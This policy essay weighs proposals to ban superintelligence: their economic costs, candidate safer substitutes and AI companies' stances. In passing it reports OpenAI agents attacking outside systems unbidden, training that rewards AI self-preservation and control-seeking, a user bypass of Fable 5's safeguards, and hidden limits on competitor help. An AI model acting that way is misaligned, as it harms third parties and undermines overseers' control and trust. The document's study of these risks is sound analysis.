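The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely. More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. The one-sentence statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a project falls under the ban or how anyone would check.

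The second proposal is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

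- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training with more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Governments would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.
- People could go on using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

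MIRI's *Summary* adds a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. It also lists research on more efficient AI chips as restricted.

The main limit is very low. Developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. If an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching the limit takes

*10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 billion seconds*,

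or about 560,000 hours of work for one chip. At $2.50 an hour, that costs $1.4 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing for one frontier training run, the kind that produces the most capable models, at about $500 million. The draft would therefore ban training runs that cost less than 1% as much as the largest ones.

The research limits exist because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, three years of research would let a developer do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today.

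A ban on a system that nobody has built takes nothing away from anyone immediately, so the statement looks far milder than MIRI's limit. It could still lead to about the same losses, because nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. A government that wanted to be sure of stopping in time might have to adopt something like MIRI's limit.

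### What each group would lose

| | Ban on superintelligence, applied narrowly | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip makers** | Little at first, then some growth | A large part of new sales, probably within months |
| **Cloud companies** | Little at first | Training customers, and the use of some new data centres |
| **Frontier developers** | The product they hope to build | The ability to release better models |
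| **Investors** | Part of their shares' value, as soon as a ban looks likely | A larger part, equally soon |
| **Businesses that use AI** | Nothing they use now | Better tools in later years |
| **The public** | Whatever good superintelligence might do | Slower progress and a weaker economy for a time |

Among chip makers, Nvidia has the most to lose. It reported sales of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, double those of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Running existing models would still take a lot of chips, but developers could run some of them on chips they had bought for training. The restrictions on chip research would also give developers less reason to replace old chips. Nvidia has $390 billion of supply commitments, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which is nearly a year of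 data centre sales at the current rate. If customers cancelled their orders, Nvidia might still have to pay its suppliers.

The largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power, bought 56% of what Nvidia sold to data centres that quarter. They expect demand to keep growing and have built for it, so a training cap would leave them with more capacity than they need. They would also lose money on their investments in AI developers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and that Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

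Frontier developers would lose their future products but save the cost of developing them. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion a year of access to its models, and spends $25 billion running them and $20 billion on research and on training the next ones. It loses $5 billion a year. If a cap ends $18 billion of the research and training, and sales stay the same, it makes $13 billion. A cap could therefore work like the cartels Stigler described, since no newcomer could legally train a better model. However, rivals with models of similar quality would compete on price, and a price cut of a third would wipe out the profit. A developer that was behind when the cap began would have no legal way to catch up.

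Investors could lose money before a ban affected any company's sales. If $300 billion of a company's $1 trillion share value reflects hopes of superintelligence, that $300 billion disappears on the day investors believe the ban will happen. Their losses would also depend on how long the ban was expected to last. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) describes a scenario in which an international agency enforces drastic limits for two years from 2028 and people expect development to resume in 2030. Data centres would keep much of their value under such a pause, because their owners could wait for it to end. The ban in MIRI's draft has no end date and might last for decades.

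Most businesses have less at stake so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all, though use was growing rapidly. Effects on jobs and productivity appeared small. Both proposals would let these firms keep their present tools, and few are likely to campaign for ones that do not exist yet.

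If governments wait, many more businesses could have a reason to resist a limit. Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft that no existing model was dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Once a developer has trained such a model, they argue, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Businesses might then lose software they had come to depend on.

### How large the industry is

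In his talk, Scher compared a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's share value of $4 trillion. The CFC figure is a year's sales, whereas share value is what investors will pay today for a claim on all of a company's future profits, and it can change quickly. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*, reports a fall of 23% in the week when Nvidia announced that its sales had doubled. Nvidia's chief executive had recently left, and Reuters had reported that a regulator was examining the company's accounts.

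A fairer comparison uses yearly sales throughout.

| | Yearly sales | In 2026 dollars | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whale products, 1982** | $70 million to $350 million | $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion | 0.0006% to 0.003% |
| **CFCs, late 1980s** | $1 billion to $3 billion | $3 billion to $9 billion | 0.006% to 0.02% |
| **Cigarettes, about 2024** | $800 billion | $840 billion | 0.7% |
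| **Nvidia's data centre sales, 2026** | $430 billion | $430 billion | 0.3% |
| **US data centres and their equipment, 2026** | $840 billion | $840 billion | 0.7% |

The conversions assume that American prices have risen about 3.4-fold since 1982, 2.9-fold since 1987 and 5% since 2024. World output was roughly $11.5 trillion, $17.5 trillion and $111 trillion in those years and is about $125 trillion now. Nvidia's figure is its latest quarter multiplied by four. The last row shows investment rather than sales and comes from Furman (2026), *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*.

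These figures are rough. The whale prices are guesses, and the cigarette figure includes taxes, which governments keep. The last row leaves out data centres in other countries but includes some that Americans would have built without AI. Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimates that spending above its earlier trend came to 1.3% of American output, or about $440 billion a year. The AI rows overlap because Nvidia's American customers account for part of the $840 billion. The table omits the sales of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic because they spend much of that income on computing, so adding all of it would count some money twice.

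Scher's two figures differ by a factor of 400, yet he guessed that the AI industry was only roughly 30 times as large as the CFC industry. His guess is more accurate than the figures he based it on. As a share of world output, Nvidia's data centre sales are 20 to 60 times as large as CFC sales were, and American data centre spending is 40 to 120 times as large.

Of the three industries that the older agreements covered, only the cigarette industry is as large as AI, and the tobacco treaty allowed cigarette sales to continue. Governments have never used a treaty of this kind to stop an industry that large.

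A training cap would ban an activity much smaller than the industry around it. The safety report projects that each next-generation model will need $1 billion to $10 billion of computing. If five developers each trained two models a year at $5 billion apiece, they would spend $50 billion a year, or 0.04% of world output, which is only about two to seven times the CFC industry's share. DuPont's warnings in the 1970s relied on a similar difference in size between CFC makers and the businesses that used CFCs. But those users could switch to other chemicals, whereas much of the new data centre capacity will pay for itself only if AI keeps improving.

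The industry is also growing, so the comparison will probably become less favorable to a ban every year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of American output a year.

### Who would bear the losses

A handful of firms would lose the most. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies the machines TSMC needs. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, a cap that halved its profits would cost it about $130 billion in the first year, so a $50 million campaign would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a cap by 1 in 2,600. In the invented example that introduced Olson's theory, each firm had only $200 million at stake.

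However, these companies have many more shareholders than the whaling companies ever did. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies in the main index of large American firms, including eight utilities. In October they made up almost 49% of its value, so a 30% fall in their shares would have cost someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index nearly $15,000. Nvidia's later fall will have reduced that percentage, but anyone whose pension follows the index still has a large part of it invested in AI.

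A loss of that size is much larger than the few extra dollars that buyers paid for a refrigerator without CFCs, but it would still not make lobbying worthwhile for the person. If a dollar of lobbying shifts the odds by six billionths, as in the earlier example, it is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to somebody with $14,600 at risk. Shareholders would matter in other ways, because they vote, politicians watch the stock market, and AI companies can present their own losses as a threat to everybody's pension.

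A binding limit might hurt the wider economy less than the size of the boom suggests. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data centre building has raised American output by only about 0.3%, because roughly three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. The rise in share prices makes people feel richer and spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6%. If the building and the share price gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The first-year loss comes to about $170 billion, or $500 per American.

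*We need a hardware moratorium now*, an online essay in favour of a halt, is much more pessimistic and predicts a severe fall in the markets and probably a recession. It cites a warning from Deutsche Bank that the United States would have been close to a recession in 2025 without AI investment. Such estimates can overstate the danger if they count spending on data centres without subtracting imported equipment. But Furman warns that his is only one model, and it assumes that people base their expectations on past patterns. Investors would have no such pattern to go by after a sudden treaty, and lenders who had financed data centres might panic. Furman's figure therefore seems more useful for a gradual limit than for an immediate halt.

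Some people would gain from a smaller boom. AI data centres have pushed up the price of memory chips, which also go into phones and computers. Furman adds that the boom has raised interest rates, which holds back house building. Few of these people are likely to connect their costs with AI training, so supporters of a treaty can expect little help from them.

### What the public would gain

The main benefit of either ban would be a lower risk of catastrophe. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes how the economist Chad Jones estimates the dollar value of reducing that risk. American regulators generally value preventing one death at $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, about as much as the American economy produces per person in a year. By the same method, Furman's $500 loss would be worth accepting if the limit reduced each person's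 risk of death by 1 in 20,000.

This sum leaves out what people would lose if AI stopped improving. If AI would otherwise add one percentage point a year to economic growth, a 20-year ban would cost around $220,000 per American, given that average output per person is now about $99,000. To be worth this cost, the ban would have to reduce the risk of death by more than 2.2 percentage points. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues, so even a long ban could be worth it, but only if it removed a good part of the risk instead of just delaying it.

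How much people would lose from a binding limit depends heavily on how fast AI is expected to make the economy grow. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that AI able to replace human workers could make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. If so, stopping it would be like banning electricity in 1880. A ban might also prevent AI from saving lives by speeding up medical research.

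The losses could be smaller if people still have a lot to learn about using existing models. *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, another forum post, asks how much of the benefit would remain if developers stopped training frontier models but businesses kept adapting today's models and building better software around them. Its author found no good analysis of the question. Without such an analysis, nobody can say with much confidence whether the public would gain or lose from a long ban.

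### How organised the two sides are

Olson's theory predicts that people who would each gain a little safety will leave the campaigning to others. Signing a statement takes almost no effort, so 71,000 signatures are weak evidence against the theory. The signatories do hold an unusually wide range of political views. The Future of Life Institute lists eight Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

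Existing organisations may matter more. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call for people to stay in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the main US union federation, and several religious groups. People join unions for help with pay and working conditions, the kind of separate reward that Olson thought could hold a large group together. Unions therefore already have staff and money they can use for other causes. But they may care more about jobs than about extinction, and a ban on superintelligence would leave many job-replacing systems legal.

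The *#TeamHuman* campaign, led by popular video makers, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". It advertises more than 300 million combined subscribers. That total counts people who follow several of the channels more than once, and subscribers may not share the makers' opinions, but the campaign can reach them for little money.

Opinion polls also show public support for caution. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a ban, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned that a limit could reduce their pensions.

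AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the election debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who want strict rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. These were initial sums, and spending was probably higher by the November 2026 elections.

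Both groups have concentrated on American laws, so their budgets are a poor guide to what companies would spend against a treaty. At its current rate of profit, Nvidia earns $100 million in about three and a half hours. If a treaty seriously threatened Nvidia's sales, the company would have reason to spend far more than either group started with.

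## Whether there are substitutes for the AI that a ban would forbid

Refrigerator makers were able to stop using CFCs because chemists could make refrigerants without chlorine. A substitute for a banned kind of AI would likewise have to do the buyer's job, cost little more, and lack the property that led governments to ban the original.

People fear AI for at least two reasons. Criminals and hostile states might use it to help carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Humans might also lose control of a very capable system that pursues goals nobody gave it, which is the main concern of MIRI's draft treaty. A substitute could remove one danger and leave the other, much as HFCs, which replaced CFCs, spared the ozone layer but warmed the climate.

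### Is the danger a side effect?

The main objection to looking for a substitute is that AI's usefulness may be inseparable from its danger. CFCs damaged the ozone layer because they contained chlorine, and refrigerators could run on coolants without it. Buyers of AI pay for general ability, such as planning, writing software and solving unfamiliar problems, and these same abilities would make an uncontrolled system dangerous. If the two can't be separated, any AI safe enough to be allowed under a ban would be too weak to replace what the ban forbids.

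One argument that substitutes exist is that an AI's ability does no harm by itself. LawZero, a nonprofit that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, divides agency into intelligence, pursuit of goals, and means of acting on the world. It proposes to increase intelligence and limit the other two. Misuse also requires a malicious user, so a developer can try to keep dangerous abilities away from users it doesn't know. Under a ban, buyers might therefore still get most of the ability they pay for. How much they could get varies among the four candidate substitutes that people have proposed or already sell.

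### Cheaper versions of existing models

The simplest possible substitute is today's models at a lower price. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

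How fast costs fall depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they usually fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites research in which they fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. An earlier study by Epoch AI found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year.

An example with invented numbers shows how lower prices could benefit a buyer if a treaty stopped models from becoming more capable. Suppose a business has 1,000 tasks a month, each worth $2 if AI can do it. An existing model can do 400 of them, and a more capable one could do 700. Both cost $1.30 a task at first, and the price falls 13-fold each year.

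| | Price per task | Monthly gain from the existing model | Monthly gain from the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | $1.30 | $280 | $490 |
| **After one year** | 10 cents | $760 | $1,330 |
| **After two years** | Under 1 cent | $797 | $1,395 |

The business's gain from the existing model nearly triples in the first year, so the business might hardly mind the ceiling at first. But the gain can never exceed $800, however cheap the model becomes, and by the second year the ceiling costs the business about $600 a month. Lower prices therefore make up for a short pause much better than for a long one.

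How well existing models could substitute for the banned ones depends largely on how many valuable tasks existing models can't do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. But that work is research, which is demanding, and many American firms still barely use the models they already have.

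Prices might also fall more slowly under a treaty. Some of the past decline came from better chips and from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones, and MIRI's draft would restrict research on both. The draft would also limit training to 10²⁴ operations, which is less than some fairly economical models of 2025 took to train. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Companies could keep selling these models but could not train successors on the same scale.

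A milder treaty could allow research on efficiency, but this would weaken the training limit. Cheaper models also weaken the limit. If the price falls 13-fold, a buyer can run 13 copies for what one used to cost, or let a single copy work much longer on a hard problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such gains could undermine a treaty that mainly limits training.

Existing models are a safer choice than unknown successors because they have a record that people can examine. They can still be misused, and low prices make misuse harder to prevent. Nobody can supervise what people do with a model on their own computer, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the most capable models.

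The short lag also hurts developers, because a company selling a fixed level of ability will soon face very cheap competition. By contrast, few of DuPont's rivals could afford the factories needed to make its CFC substitutes.

### Systems for a single field

MIRI's draft treaty would allow AI systems built for one purpose. In some fields, such as weather forecasting, these already do everything users need without a general-purpose model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most AI models for science come from universities and governments, although companies lead in weather and climate. Much of this work could therefore continue even if a treaty badly hurt the frontier developers.

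Biology offers modest evidence that general models are overtaking specialised ones. Protein language models learn patterns from large collections of protein sequences and can predict what a change to a protein will do. Anthropic compared some of them with its general models on a gene therapy problem, predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Its most capable models did better than the protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The evidence is only modest because Anthropic sells the general models and describes the task as the simplest of its kind.

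Another Anthropic experiment suggests that general and specialised models can work together. Anthropic's general model Claude Mythos 5 spent more than a week designing and training a small system to recognise cells that play the same role in different animals, using data from 138 species. The small system outperformed a system 100 times larger that was recently published in *Science*. If a treaty left existing general models in use, scientists could keep using them to build specialised ones.

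But a specialised system usually replaces a tool rather than a worker. In a drug design experiment, Mythos 5, a general model, chose where on a protein a drug should attach, ran specialised design software and recovered when a step failed. Nine of the 14 target proteins yielded strong drug candidates. Human scientists could use the same software, so the general model added the scientist's part of the work. A business that wants AI to do most of an employee's work would need either a general model or a separate system for each part of the job.

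Specialisation largely removes the danger that an AI will escape human control. A system that only predicts how viral shells assemble, for example, is very unlikely to escape, but it could help somebody design a harmful virus. A treaty that exempted narrow systems would therefore still need separate rules for some of them.

### An AI with no goals of its own

Bengio wants to keep AI's general ability and remove its goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he traces unwanted goals to how developers train current models. The models first learn to imitate text by people, who have goals. Developers then train them by trial and error, rewarding outputs that complete a task or please a human judge. Staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal, so training can encourage both without anybody intending it.

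Yoshua Bengio's alternative, "Scientist AI", would estimate the probability that a given statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages.

1. Software labels the training data. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the record becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true whatever the shape of the Earth. Only measurements, proofs, the output of computer programs and similar evidence count as direct facts.
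2. Training adjusts the predictor to explain these records. It has to give a probability that the Earth really is flat, and also weigh other explanations, such as the writer belonging to a group with false beliefs. Training never rewards an answer for what happens after somebody acts on it.
3. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to compare the odds of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the odds rise about tenfold, and the code would probably withhold it.

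The mathematical argument concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor:

*chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C*

If untrained predictors are grouped by accuracy, *R* is the share of dangerous ones in the group where that share is highest. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. They expect *C* to be small because training does not reward predictors for causing particular outcomes.

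Bengio and colleagues illustrate *R* with a predictor that checks a mental health chatbot's replies. Suppose serious harm to 100 users requires 10,000 wrong judgements, and 1 predictor in 100 would make any given one of them. If the errors were independent, 1 predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The theorem does not assume independence, and the errors might well have a common cause. If one predictor in a million had a flaw that caused all 10,000 errors, *R* would be at least one in a million. Nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments could show that *R* is too large but could not, on their own, prove that it is small enough.

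By late 2026 Scientist AI was still mostly a design. The July paper sets requirements for the labelling software but does not supply it. LawZero had published papers about the design and an experiment on existing open models, but no trained Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing to train and test the main components. Be Giant's November article *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

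LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, many buyers want an agent that does the work, which takes more than accurate predictions. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio acknowledged that the world is demanding agents with goals. LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail that would block harmful actions by other companies' agents. It would make those agents safer but not replace them.

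Bengio's next step is to build an agent out of the predictor. Software would use the predictor to find the action most likely to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety condition, and then carry it out. An agent that searches through many possible actions might find one that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, so Bengio also wants the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is. The July paper's safety argument covers neither such agents nor deliberate misuse. Somebody could presumably build a similar agent without the safety condition.

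Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that critics doubt the design would be so sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that the design can use the same raw data and most of the same tools as current models, and that building it does not have to take a decade.

### Powerful models with restrictions

Of the four candidates, only restricted versions of powerful models are already frontier developers' main product. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5. When smaller AI systems called classifiers detected a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

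More than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models. Mythos 5 had the same price as Fable 5, so buyers paid the extra for Fable 5's ability rather than its restrictions.

The share of sessions that a ban affects can understate how much value buyers lose. Suppose 950 sessions are worth $1 each and 50 sessions in biology and security are worth $20 each. If the weaker model delivers 70% of the value in those 50 sessions and all of it in the rest, buyers lose $300 of $1,950, or about 15%, though only 5% of sessions are affected.

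Much of the loss was concentrated among biologists. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5 still could not be used for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic explains that useful and dangerous work often overlap. For example, scientists grow a live pathogen to make a vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by studying snake venom. A verification programme now gives some life scientists access to models with looser safeguards, much as the Montreal Protocol exempts essential uses.

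Users can also get around the restrictions. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls because researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed little, since weaker models could find the same flaws, but says that making any model fully resistant to such bypasses is probably impossible.

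Most of these safeguards protect against misuse by users and do little about goals the model itself might have. A developer also has to train the unrestricted model before adding restrictions, so someone who stole the model could remove the classifiers. Fable 5 is therefore closer to a CFC refrigerator with better seals than to one that uses a substitute for CFCs.

One restriction does bear on the development of superintelligence. Anthropic, quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said that Fable 5 also limits its help with building competing models, without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A treaty that restricted AI research could require similar limits with little effect on ordinary buyers, if governments found a way to check hidden safeguards.

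### How far usefulness and danger come apart

| | What buyers would give up | Danger from misuse | Danger of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper existing models** | Tasks that no current model can do | Remains | Limited while the ceiling holds |
| **Systems for one field** | Work that crosses fields | Remains in fields such as biology | Mostly removed |
| **Scientist AI** | Unknown until somebody builds one | Remains | Removed if the theory is right |
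| **Restricted models** | Some security work and most professional biology | Reduced | Remains |

None of the four candidates passes the whole test yet. The objection is right about the most valuable use of AI, doing a skilled person's work across many tasks. Only one candidate might keep that ability and remove the danger of losing control, and nobody has built it. But the objection goes too far if it means that every useful system is dangerous. A weather model is useful and nearly harmless, and most of Fable 5's customers lost almost nothing because of its restrictions.

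Dangerous uses of AI may become harder to separate from harmless ones as models become more capable. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but when it released Fable 5 it blocked almost all biology because it was no longer sure the narrow blocks were enough. After two months of research, it removed most of the unnecessary blocks on everyday questions. The overlap between dangerous and harmless uses therefore depends partly on how good the safeguards are, and further research could reduce it.

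### Could a limit bring about the missing research?

Dugoua's patent counts suggest that a limit on CFCs prompted much of the work that made substitutes usable. Something similar happened on a small scale during the 18 days of export controls on Fable 5, when Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work. But improving a filter is much easier than inventing a new kind of AI, and Anthropic had already doubled its safeguards staff before the launch, without any such order.

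The harder research has little funding at present. LawZero started with $40 million from donors. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 million every nine hours.

A binding limit could change this if companies expected to profit from a safer design. Suppose the research would cost $2 billion and have a 30% chance of success, and a successful design would earn $10 billion, but only if the limit was still in force. The research is worth paying for if

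*chance that the limit lasts × 30% × $10 billion > $2 billion*,

which requires a chance of at least 67%. If regulators would recognise a successful design only half the time, the expected return could never exceed $1.5 billion, and no company would do the research even if it was certain the limit would last.

A safe substitute was easier to recognize for CFCs, because scientists could estimate how much ozone a new compound would destroy before anyone built a factory to make it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI has hidden goals. Companies would also have to expect a substitute to be legal before they would develop it. MIRI's limit is based on the number of computing operations, whatever the AI's design, so it would also forbid a large Scientist AI.

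Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their restrictions, including years of successful research on controlling AI and agreement among experts that the methods work. But if governments lifted the restrictions for everyone at once, a company that had paid for the research would gain little more than rivals that had paid nothing. By Olson's reasoning, each company would leave the work to others. DuPont could patent its processes and sell the result. Exempting each AI design that passed an agreed test would give companies an incentive closer to DuPont's.

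A limit can also encourage the wrong research. The Montreal Protocol limited the harmful chemicals themselves, but a training cap limits computing power, which encourages research into training models with less of it. That research would weaken the cap without making the models any safer.

A modest limit might avoid these problems. It would ban the largest training runs except for designs that pass safety tests, and regulators would tighten the tests as research improved. This would work like the ratchet that Dugoua describes for CFCs, and slower progress elsewhere would give projects such as Scientist AI time to catch up. It would be riskier than the ozone version because governments might be unable to correct the mistake if a superintelligence passed the tests and then proved unsafe. Governments let companies use HCFCs for decades because a partly safe coolant did limited damage.

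## Whether AI companies have broken ranks

No AI developer has a safe substitute ready to sell, but DuPont did not have one either when it came out for limits on CFCs in 1986. DuPont's case suggests four tests of whether a company has commercial reasons to support a limit on its own product:

1. The company fears stricter rules at home if there is no agreement.
2. Its present product earns little.
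3. It expects an advantage in selling the replacement.
4. The agreement binds its rivals.

A company can fail all four tests and still want a limit because its managers are frightened of what they are building, but one that passes them is more likely to keep supporting the limit once it starts to cost the company money.

### What companies and employees asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,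 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI backed the letter as a company, but placed the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future".

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies had to slow how fast they made models more capable. He wrote this because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

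Three rivals backed Dario Amodei within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

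Amodei published his outline for a US law on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main terms. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

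Amodei also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. As he describes it, the company could still sell the new model during the wait. He still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

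Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

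| | What they supported | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| **July letter** | Tools for slowing AI development | No call to use them yet |
| **Amodei** | A US law with power to block training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Against a general pause |
| **Altman** | Shared limits on capability that rise as safeguards improve | No first limit and no enforcer |
| **Hassabis** | Amodei's September plan in outline, and later the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI | Details left open |
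| **Musk** | Amodei's September essay | Three words of agreement |

The wait would probably delay superintelligence by less than Amodei wants. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would put off superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they are not independent confirmation.

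### The companies that have said less

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that there was "no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). That commits Microsoft to very little, since almost any law would count as regulation.

Some of Meta's employees signed the July letter, but the company is not known to have endorsed Amodei's plan. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, saying the code went well beyond what EU law required. Nvidia is not known to support a limit on training either. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI.

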